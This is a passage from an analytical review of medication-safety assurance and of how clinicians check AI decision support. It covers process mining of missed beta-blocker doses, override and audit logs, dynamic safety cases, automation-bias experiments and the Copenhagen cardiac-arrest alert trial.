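The experts had expected epidurals to lower blood pressure, and low blood pressure to make nurses withhold the drug. The software instead linked the epidural directly to the drug and found no direct link between the epidural and low blood pressure. The team wondered whether drugs that raise blood pressure had hidden the effect, but the diagram did not change when they counted patients on those drugs as having low blood pressure.

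A workaround by the nurses would explain the pattern. A nurse who knows that epidurals and beta-blockers can together cause a severe fall in blood pressure might withhold the beta-blocker from anyone with an epidural, even if the latest reading is normal. The experts' table did not include this rule of thumb, and finding it would have been good evidence that the framework is useful.

The team then used process mining, which reconstructs the order of events from time-stamped records, on 141 cases with an epidural. Low blood pressure followed the epidural in 88 of them (62%). After this analysis, *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* rejects the workaround as an explanation. The thesis describes the same case without the process mining and leaves that explanation open, suggesting that researchers ask the clinicians or watch them at work.

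The thesis is rightly the more cautious of the two. Jia notes there that process mining cannot explicitly identify an activity that did not happen, because it leaves no event or timestamp. The suspected workaround was to omit a drug. Even a complete sequence of events would not show whether a nurse omitted it because of the epidural, because of a doctor's spoken instruction or because the pharmacy had not sent it. One conversation with an experienced nurse might have been more informative, but the team had no access to the staff who had treated these patients.

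Both versions also drop the epidural from the safety argument, because the network showed no link between epidurals and low blood pressure. The argument starts from the claim that the hospital controls the risk of atrial fibrillation, and divides it into claims about prescribing, dispensing and giving the drug. One of the most detailed claims, that the hospital controls omissions due to low blood pressure, no longer mentions epidurals.

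The 88 cases are a reason to doubt that revision. The link may be missing only because the data used a single morning reading, an explanation also given in the thesis. Blood pressure can fall after an epidural and recover before the nurse measures it. The 62% does not prove that epidurals were responsible, because many patients have low blood pressure after major surgery. Testing that would require a comparison with similar patients who had no epidural. But an analyst should have stronger evidence than this before removing a medically plausible cause. The entry could have stayed in the analysis as unresolved.

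The diagram also depended on a setting called the equivalent sample size, which the analysts had to choose. Higher values generally produced more links, and Jia acknowledges that there is no accepted rule for choosing the value. Another reasonable value might have produced a different diagram, and therefore a different safety argument.

### How far to trust the 11 points

The difference between 60% and 49% comes from observational data, not a randomized trial. Patients who missed their beta-blockers may have been sicker in ways that also made atrial fibrillation more likely, which would exaggerate the drug's benefit. The comparison could also understate the benefit if doctors gave beta-blockers to patients whose heart rhythm had already become irregular.

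The diagnosis codes applied to the whole hospital stay, so the team could not exclude patients who had atrial fibrillation before surgery. The thesis also says the codes were those beginning with 427, a group that covers many heart rhythm disorders, including cardiac arrest. If the team used the entire group, it counted some other disorders as atrial fibrillation.

The network was also poor at predicting which patients would develop atrial fibrillation. When the team tested it on a fifth of the data, it identified only 6% of the patients who had the condition (its sensitivity). Its specificity was 98% and its overall accuracy was 72%. These three figures imply that about 28% of the test patients had the condition, so predicting that nobody had it would have been about as accurate. A model can predict individuals badly and still estimate a group's average well, but the low sensitivity suggests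 that much of what determines atrial fibrillation lay outside the six variables.

### The cause that was not in the data

Jia suggests that understaffing might be the most likely reason for a missed beta-blocker, but the team had no staffing data to test this. It could examine only the first of the five listed causes, yet the thesis concludes that the case showed that "the majority of predicted hazard causes do arise".

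The published percentages give a rough idea of how much the records leave out. Even when blood pressure was not low, 55% of these patients did not receive the drug within 24 hours. If all of them had low blood pressure, the figure would be 76%. So even if the link is entirely causal, low blood pressure could account for at most 21 of every 76 omissions, or 28%. Some of the rest were probably sensible decisions or doses given after 24 hours, and others could have been lapses on a short-staffed shift.

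An analysis updated in this way can mislead a hospital. Managers may deal with low blood pressure before understaffing because the analysis now gives a figure for low blood pressure but only an opinion about understaffing. The thesis proposes stronger controls for low blood pressure, and says that an effective control should reduce its effect on whether patients receive the drug. Nurses could meet that test by giving beta-blockers to patients whose blood pressure is too low for the drug. The team had recognised in its hazard analysis that withholding the drug can be right, but the variable "not receiving" does not separate right decisions from wrong ones.

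Drug charts also don't always show whether a patient missed a dose, or why. *Bedside Medication Management* lists unsigned dose records among the three most common kinds of omission in hospital studies, but an unsigned dose may have been given. The paper also cites a British study of 5,708 patients in which 30% missed at least one dose without a valid clinical reason, and about half of those patients had refused a medicine. Refusal was not among the five causes that the beta-blocker team listed. In some systems, nurses record a reason for a missed dose. The codes in *Use of an Electronic Medication Administration Record (eMAR) for Surveillance* include a lack of access to a vein, a drug the pharmacy has not sent, and "not specified/other/unclear", which a nurse in a hurry might well choose.

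Hospitals hold staffing data, usually in a separate system. Bensaadi, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Using an Innovative Data Warehouse to Determine Nurse Staffing Indicators*, linked personnel records to reported medication errors in 31 units of a Montreal hospital. Staff had reported at least one error on 2,813 of 85,486 shifts. Neither total staff hours per patient hour nor overtime was clearly linked to errors. Errors were less common when registered nurses worked a larger share of the hours. In the model, a rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with about 7% lower odds of an error on a shift.

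This result doesn't rule out an effect of understaffing, because nurses reported the errors themselves. If an understaffed shift produces more errors but leaves less time to report them, the two effects can cancel out. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem. It compares staffing on 32 British wards with the electronic timestamps of nurses' vital signs records, so nobody had to report being late. A hospital could likewise compare staffing with the times at which doctors open AI recommendations.

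### Applying the scheme to an AI tool

The framework would apply to AI decision support if the work under study included the AI's recommendation and the clinician's response. For example, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes software for emergency department triage that predicts whether a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5 within seconds and displays the reasons. The nurse can choose a different level.

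Analysts would first write down the imagined work, in which the nurse reads the recommendation, compares it with the patient and changes it if it is wrong. They would then use SHARD to identify ways this could fail, such as a recommendation that appears after the nurse has decided, or a nurse who accepts it without looking at the patient. For the observed work, they would need the recommended level, the nurse's level, the time between them, the number of patients waiting, the number of nurses on duty and what later happened to the patient. They could then test whether nurses follow wrong recommendations more often when the department is crowded. If so, the hazard log should list the nurse's check as a weaker safeguard at those times.

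The hardest part is deciding which recommendations were wrong. A patient whose urgency the software rated too low may become critically ill because of the wait. Admission to intensive care would then reflect the error as well as the original illness. Independent clinicians could review a sample of cases using only what was known on arrival. This takes more work than a database query, but it avoids judging the software by outcomes it helped to produce.

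A simple override rate is a poor substitute. In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 recommendations on ordinary shifts and 1,000 on busy ones.

| | Ordinary shifts | Busy shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that nurses override | 70 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations that nurses override | 45 | 75 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Wrong recommendations that nurses follow | 30 | 60 |

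Nurses let through twice as many errors on busy shifts, but a dashboard showing only the override rate would show no change.

### What override logs contain

Published override rates have the same weakness. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* gives rates of about 15% to 23% for seven tools that detect bleeding in the brain. Each tool's override rate is higher than both its false positive rate and its false negative rate. The rates do not show how many errors users caught, but if the figures describe the same scans, users must have overridden some correct results.

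*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), by an author at a health care company and colleagues, is more hopeful. Earlier studies found that clinicians override 46% to 96% of medication alerts, and most commentators treat this as a failure of the alerts. The paper argues that each override is valuable training data, because a clinician has reviewed the recommendation, weighed it against knowledge of the patient and preferred something else. This describes work-as-imagined, since some overrides are only clicks to clear the screen, as at the VA. Software trained on them would learn from clinicians' haste as well as their judgement.

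Override records are more useful when someone investigates the circumstances of each override. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports on ordinary rule-based alerts in a hospital. One alert prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but it appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so dismissing it might be reasonable. The remedy is to change when the alert appears, and more training for the doctors would not help. Another alert appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record, and its override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were.

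### Audit logs and the use of AI

Audit logs contain more detail than override logs. Hospitals originally kept audit logs for security, to see who had opened which record. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who opens a brain scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log entry may contain the time, the user and role, the patient, the action, the item opened and the workstation. The entry could reflect a routine review or a gap in coordination, depending on what the protocol required at that point, how ill the patient was and who had already looked. Analysts have to infer which from the surrounding entries.

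Several recent studies use such logs to examine AI tools. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the software's instructions raised usage from 12% to 20%. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave staff more to review. The log reveals the mistaken assumption that messages generally need an answer. It is less informative about safety, since a clinician may have read and rejected an unused draft, or nobody may have opened it.

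Records of AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, are similarly ambiguous. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 166 of 329 emergency clinicians used the scribe, and 17,780 recordings led to 13,400 signed notes. The totals do not show why about a quarter of the recordings produced no signed note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* compares drafts with final versions and points out that overall similarity scores do not show what changed. Correcting "left" to "right" barely alters the score but could prevent an operation on the wrong side. An unedited note, like a pathologist's agreement with Paige's software, does not show whether anyone checked the AI's output.

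Logs may also help to estimate workload, which the beta-blocker study could not measure. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* uses them to estimate the mental demands on clinicians, and notes that this avoids the change in behaviour that an observer can cause. An analyst could combine such an estimate with the staffing rota to see whether doctors spend less time on AI output when both indicate a heavy workload.

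Process mining has so far contributed more to the study of patient flow than of AI use. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) analysed 1,820 stays and had to handle bursts of events with identical timestamps. It treated how to handle each burst as a modelling choice, which reduced the log by 33%. Such bursts can also mislead studies of AI tools. If a nurse enters an hour's work at once, the log records when the nurse typed it, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the nurse acted after seeing a recommendation.

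### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Jia suggests connecting the framework to a dynamic safety case, in which the evidence, and possibly the argument, changes as the system operates. An ordinary safety case records what people believed when the hospital switched the software on. With a dynamic one, people would have to re-examine the claim that "the clinician reviews the recommendation" if the logs suggested that clinicians had stopped. A dynamic safety case also needs agreed thresholds for alerting someone, or it will produce so many updates that nobody reads them.

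*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes to automate part of this. Subjective logic divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In a common version, analysts calculate belief and disbelief by dividing the number of observations for and against the claim by the total number of observations plus two. The remainder is uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose doctors opened the patient's chart before acting on 90 of 98 AI recommendations. Belief in the claim that they consult the chart is then 0.90, disbelief 0.08 and uncertainty 0.02. But if all eight failures happened at night, when there were only 18 recommendations, belief for the night shift is 0.50. The method can reveal this only if the hospital supplies separate figures for nights.

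Much of the monitoring that could supply evidence for a dynamic safety case concerns the software. *AEGIS* oversees medical AI that developers keep retraining, checking whether a new version is fit to release and whether the current one is still safe in use. In a test on sepsis data from 20,336 patients, it raised an alarm about the current version when the patient data had shifted sharply, although the proposed replacement had passed its checks. These checks measure accuracy and changes in the data, so they would not detect that doctors on a ward had stopped reading the output.

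Newer proposals also cover the people who work with the software. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists doctors overriding the algorithm, staff training and use outside the instructions among the things to monitor after deployment. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* goes further for software that acts over a long period of a patient's care. Its safety case would name the responsible reviewers and state how quickly they must respond, and the hospital would reconsider the software's authority as the patient's condition and the supervision changed. For example, the software could lose permission to act alone on a night when the named reviewer was covering three wards, even if the software had not changed. The proposal's value would depend on the hospital having an up-to-date, accurate record of who was available.

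Staff will also notice if managers use the logs to judge them. Eberhard and colleagues distinguish studying workflows and teams from assessing or disciplining individuals, which they consider high-risk and in need of separate justification and oversight. Keeping the two apart also helps keep the logs reliable, because a doctor who knows that the hospital counts opened charts can open each one for a second. The safety case would then look stronger even though the checking had not improved.

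## What experiments show about clinicians checking AI advice

Hospital records rarely show which AI recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers write the wrong recommendations themselves, so they can count how many a clinician catches. They can also give dozens of people the same case, or give them less time. Clinicians have caught most of the planted errors in some experiments and missed most of them in others. Very few experiments have varied the workload.

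### Intensive care doctors given unsafe doses

The closest test of the invented hazard-log entry for AI Clinician comes from the university that built the software. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctor then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could change the prescription. For two of the patients, the recommendation was an extreme overdose or underdose, such as far more vasopressor for someone whose blood pressure was already high.

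Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, 92% "rejected", because it also counts those the doctor did not stop but asked for a senior colleague's opinion on. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so the higher figure depends on a senior colleague being available, and there may not be one on a thinly staffed night shift.

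Some of the remaining 17% may reflect real disagreement about treatment. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels when the team piloted the cases.

The team also tracked where 19 of the doctors looked. Unsafe advice made them look longer at the AI screen, but not at the AI's explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. The doctors probably recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen. A doctor who reads the recommendation before assessing the patient can't make that comparison.

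Each doctor saw two cases with unsafe recommendations. In one of them, a nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation.

Nobody hurried the doctors. The researchers had planned about seven minutes per patient, and the doctors could take longer.

### Errors in drafts and diagnoses

Doctors did much worse when they had to find errors in finished text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the errors in each faulty draft, and only one doctor addressed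 all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

The intensive care doctors caught 83% of errors and the primary care doctors about 33%. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. The intensive care doctors had chosen a dose before they saw the advice, the errors were extreme, and somebody asked them directly whether to stop the recommendation. The primary care doctors started from a fluent draft, and when a draft omits a warning, there is nothing on the screen to correct. Two studies cannot establish which difference mattered most, but a hazard analyst has good reason not to use one catch rate for every kind of review.

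Training did not fully protect doctors from errors in AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

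Only half the cases contained planted errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion may have been larger. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the result is mainly about the doctors. A better model would make fewer errors, but they would not necessarily be easier to spot.

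Everyone in the trial had taken the course and could use the AI, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. On the second question, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which diagnostic accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than without AI.

Imaging experiments have also found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

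| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted more than twice the proportion of wrong AI suggestions that the least experienced did, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong. A hospital that leaves junior staff in charge overnight could therefore catch a smaller proportion of the AI's errors at night, even when those staff are not busy.

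Explanations, which the FDA recommends for exempt software, are another common safeguard. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which had tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because they made its bad advice more convincing.

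### When doctors notice an error but doubt themselves

A clinician who notices an error still has to overrule the software. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on Shared CAIRE, a British project that studied this step in simulated consultations. Twenty-one NHS doctors each handled three cases, with actors playing the patients. The diabetes specialists had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and the obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section.

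The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance and displayed it in a mock electronic record. Each specialty had three scenarios. The AI's recommendation agreed with clinical guidance in one and contradicted it in another. In the third, the right decision was unclear and the AI presented only one option. The researchers compared six designs, and each doctor tried three.

| Design | What happens |
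|---|---|
| Traditional | The doctor and patient decide without AI. |
| Prevalent | The AI makes a recommendation, which the doctor accepts or replaces. |
| No recommendation | The AI highlights relevant information, such as the risks of each option. |
| Recommendation with information | The AI provides both. |
| Conversational, for efficiency | The AI talks to the patient and they agree on a decision. The doctor signs it off or arranges a consultation. |
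| Conversational, for quality | The AI talks to the patient first. The doctor reads the conversation and the AI's recommendation, then sees the patient. |

Disagreement with the AI unsettled many of the doctors. In one scenario, it recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar from an earlier caesarean made that unsafe. An obstetrician said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." A diabetes doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to the patient's lifestyle, but in that scenario the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance. Reluctance to disagree with the AI can therefore improve care or harm it, depending on whether the advice is right.

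Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for doctors following the software even against their own judgement, perhaps to protect themselves from blame. Unlike automation bias, it does not require the doctor to believe the software is right. The hazard log entry "the clinician reviews the recommendation" could be true even if the doctor finds the recommendation wrong and follows it anyway.

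All the doctors expected to be liable if a patient came to harm, which is why the project describes clinicians as potential "liability sinks". This expectation could make a doctor check the AI's advice more carefully, but it could also make deferring to the advice seem safer, because a doctor who rejects it and is then proved wrong has to justify the rejection. The report cites research in which jurors considered it more reasonable to accept even non-standard AI advice than to reject it.

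Doctors may not foresee any of this. The report also cites an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% said they would feel confident ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. This answer records the doctors' own work-as-imagined. The Shared CAIRE interviews are probably a better guide to work-as-done because they took place straight after a consultation, but they still record work-as-disclosed.

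The doctors generally preferred the design that gave information without a recommendation. The project team recommends that hospitals use only this kind of tool until product liability law changes. This advice is based on doctors' preferences and legal exposure; the study did not measure which design led doctors to catch the most errors. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with 73% of the outcomes, but that figure combines all six designs.

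When the AI had already agreed on a decision with the patient, every doctor chose to arrange a consultation rather than simply sign it off. This is reassuring, but none of them had a full waiting room, and with one, another appointment would be the most time-consuming way to check.

### Experiments that vary time pressure

Researchers have mostly studied influences other than working conditions on how clinicians check AI advice. In Jackson and colleagues' review, the four commonly studied factors were expertise, explanations, whether the AI was correct and clinicians' prior attitudes to AI. The review concentrated on clinicians and software design, so it may have missed some research on working conditions. But only two of its 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, where workload would vary naturally.

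Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. In about 7% of cases, however, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate AI advice.

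The time limit did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. Researchers often measure this movement by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

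A hospital that counted only how often pathologists deferred to wrong advice would therefore have seen no effect of time pressure. In hazard-log terms, time pressure raised the potential severity of these errors without changing their likelihood.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests how this might happen. Under time pressure, the gap between the advice and a pathologist's own first estimate mattered less. The researchers had expected hurried pathologists to favour advice that matched their estimate. If the same happens in intensive care, a hurried doctor would be less likely to reject a dose for being far from the one they had in mind. But the evidence comes from one research group, and Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other fields disagree. Some find that time pressure increases reliance on automation, and others that it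 reduces it.

Time pressure can also weaken the judgement a doctor would use to check the software. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors answered 73.2% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. AI language models scored 76.9% and 67.5% respectively. These results suggest that a hurried trainee might get more answers right by copying the AI, although the study did not test checking because the doctors received no AI advice. A hospital could reasonably accept such copying, but it could then no longer list the trainee's review as a separate risk control.

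These experiments varied the time allowed for a question or an image. None of the experiments described here varied the number of patients, the staffing or the interruptions, which change when a ward is short-staffed.

### The objection to measuring agreement

Most of these studies compare the clinician's answer with the AI's. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this is often the wrong test. They call it a "trap", an acronym for the four things researchers usually measure: trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task.

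One problem is that clinicians rarely face a simple choice between accepting and rejecting advice. A doctor might follow the software's fluid recommendation but not its vasopressor dose, or use the advice only as a prompt to think again. Experiments may also present the advice at an unrealistic time. A typical study shows it just before the clinician decides, but a hospital's system might show it after the clinician has entered the order.

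The AI may also do only part of the clinician's task. A wrong diagnosis from the AI can mislead a doctor, but it might also prompt an extra test or an early follow-up appointment that reveals the right one. Finally, clinicians may find unplanned uses for the AI, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using that explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) argues that decision-support software should help doctors reason under uncertainty, but that most of it gives them ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgement.

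An experiment from October 2026 supports part of the objection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors six complex cases and deliberately used an AI system that performed poorly on such cases. Doctors who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think weak advice helped by prompting doctors to reconsider their own assessment, a benefit that an agreement score would not measure.

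This result also complicates Shared CAIRE's guidance to avoid recommendations, because doctors given less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time. Still, the 31.8% figure is how doctors would have done by obeying the AI, and we can't tell from it how they would have done without the AI. Even the better group missed the best treatment more than 40% of the time.

Measuring only whether doctors accept or reject advice can also make a check look safer than it is, because a doctor who rejects an excessive dose may still be influenced by it and prescribe more than originally intended. In the Imperial simulation, doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

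Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues would keep measures of reliance for tasks they suit. They want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then observe it in the most realistic setting possible. A radiologist, for instance, could write an ordinary report instead of clicking "accept". Researchers could also simulate conversations with patients and colleagues, and judge the AI by whether it helps clinicians achieve their wider goals. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to such a study by testing spoken AI suggestions while doctors are still questioning the patient.

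For an infusion, the most useful measure is the dose the patient would receive. It shows when a clinician has partly relied on the advice, and it relates directly to the hazard in the log. Studies of diagnostic tools need to run longer, because the doctor may correct an early mistake after another test.

### Using a measured catch rate in the hazard log

The "low" likelihood in the invented log entry for AI Clinician was based on an assumption about the doctor's review. An analyst could replace that assumption with the 83% figure from the Imperial simulation.

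Suppose doctors in the invented intensive care unit review all 90 of a night's recommendations and, as before, one in 30 is seriously wrong.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result per night |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong recommendations | 90 ÷ 30 | 3 |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors stop | 3 × 83% | 2.5 |
| Wrong recommendations that get through | 3 × 17% | 0.5 |
| Safe recommendations that doctors stop | 87 × 29% | 25 |

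About one seriously wrong recommendation would get through every two nights. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 75% to 91%, which corresponds to three missed errors every four nights at the low end and about one at the high end. If the hospital defines "low" as less than once a month, the doctor's review does not justify a "low" rating, and either the software needs to make fewer errors or the unit needs another control.

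By this calculation, doctors would also stop about ten safe recommendations for every unsafe one, a drawback the original entry left out. Some of these refusals might be harmless, since several doses can be reasonable, but each takes time. Managers who saw 25 refusals of sound advice every night might also press doctors to accept more of it.

The 83% applies only to recommendations that doctors actually review. On the invented short-staffed night, they had time to review only 40% of the recommendations. If they chose these at random, the overall catch rate would be 40% of 83%, or 33%. The log therefore needs separate figures for how well doctors check recommendations and how often they do so. An experiment can supply the first figure, but the hospital has to measure the second on its own wards.

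### Why the catch rate may differ on a real ward

The 83% figure is probably too high for a busy ward. The doctors had volunteered, knew that researchers were watching, and had to say whether they would stop each recommendation. On a ward, a doctor can pass over a recommendation without being asked about it.

Errors were also far more common than they should be in practice. The researchers planted them in a third of the intensive care cases, and the other experiments with a known error rate had errors in 22% to 50% of cases. Doctors have good reason to stay alert when one recommendation in three is unsafe, but they may be less alert when it is one in thirty. Festor and colleagues also told participants that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, and doctors may be less cautious with a product their hospital has approved. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports another experiment with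 physicians, notes that trust may depend on whether researchers present an AI as experimental or validated.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that by using extreme doses they may have overestimated how often doctors would intervene. Real software is also more likely to fail on difficult cases, as the AI in the 2026 sepsis experiment did. Interviews in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study with only ten clinicians, suggested that the cases the AI got wrong were much harder for the clinicians too. If so, the software and the doctor would tend to fail on the same patients, much as the doctors' and nurse's checks in the earlier calculation failed on the same busy shifts.

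The simulation also left out most of what interrupts a doctor. Participants saw one patient at a time and made a single decision about each, with no alarms from the next bed or relatives waiting to talk. They also prescribed exact doses, whereas intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the infusion. Setting a target could help on a real ward, because the nurse may notice that the patient is already above it. Doctors can also examine a real patient and watch the patient's response over several hours.

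A hospital could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the simulation with its own staff under conditions closer to a night shift. It could give each doctor 15 patients instead of six, plant only one or two subtler errors, and have a colleague phone repeatedly with other requests. Because errors would be rare, the hospital would need many more sessions to measure precisely how often doctors catch them. It could also run the same cases with and without the calls to get separate figures for busy and quiet shifts.

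## What trials, monitoring and incident reports show in live services

In a live service, clinicians receive AI advice while other patients and tasks are waiting, and researchers can measure whether the advice changes what happens to patients. Researchers find it harder to learn why the advice does or doesn't change this, because most trials measure outcomes without observing anyone at work.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

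When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the person answering the emergency call has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description, then explain how to give chest compressions. Call-takers miss about a quarter of these cases. The Danish company Corti developed software that analyses the call audio and estimates, second by second, how likely a cardiac arrest is.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of machine-learning software in Copenhagen's emergency service from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the call-taker saw an alert. Call-takers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a doctor at once. The researchers later used a national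 registry to identify the real cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the call-taker recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which the call-taker started compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all 169,049 calls it analysed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the call-takers. Its alerts also came about 20 seconds before call-takers recognised the arrest.

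The team based the trial's sample size on an optimistic version of work-as-imagined. In an earlier study, the software had recognised 10 percentage points more arrests than call-takers, and the team planned the trial to detect a difference of that size. This assumed that call-takers with alerts would do as well as the software. But the trial compared only arrests the software had flagged, and call-takers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of them. Even if call-takers in the other group had acted on every alert, the improvement would have been only 9.5 points. The published counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped a little.

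False alarms are one likely reason the alerts did not help more. Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown, 2,122 (82%) were false. The whole service had only about five alerts a day, so call-takers probably distrusted them more than they felt overwhelmed by them. The software also gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a call-taker could not tell whether it had detected something they had missed. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the call-takers more.

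Ignoring some alerts may also have been reasonable. If call-takers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. An ambulance service could decide that this is worthwhile, since it would increase such dispatches by only 2.7%, but in the trial each call-taker had to make that judgement alone during a call.

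### The Welsh follow-up

The Danish trial was not designed to explain its result. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) suggested that call-takers may have lost confidence in the software because of false alarms, or that Copenhagen's call-takers may already have been so good that there was little left to improve. They planned a study with the Welsh Ambulance Service, which was considering the same software. They would interview 15 to 20 staff about the software's safety, prepare a safety case, and measure response times and workload in a simulation. Some of the team worked for Corti.

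Much of the project depended on giving Corti access to recorded Welsh emergency calls, because the software had to cope with Welsh accents and Welsh-speaking callers. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) report in *Information governance as a socio-technical process* that negotiations lasted more than 18 months of the two-year project. The recordings could not be fully anonymous, since a voice can identify a person, and asking callers for consent might have made them relive a death. The law presumes that patients consent to data sharing for their own care, but testing software for safety did not seem to count as care.

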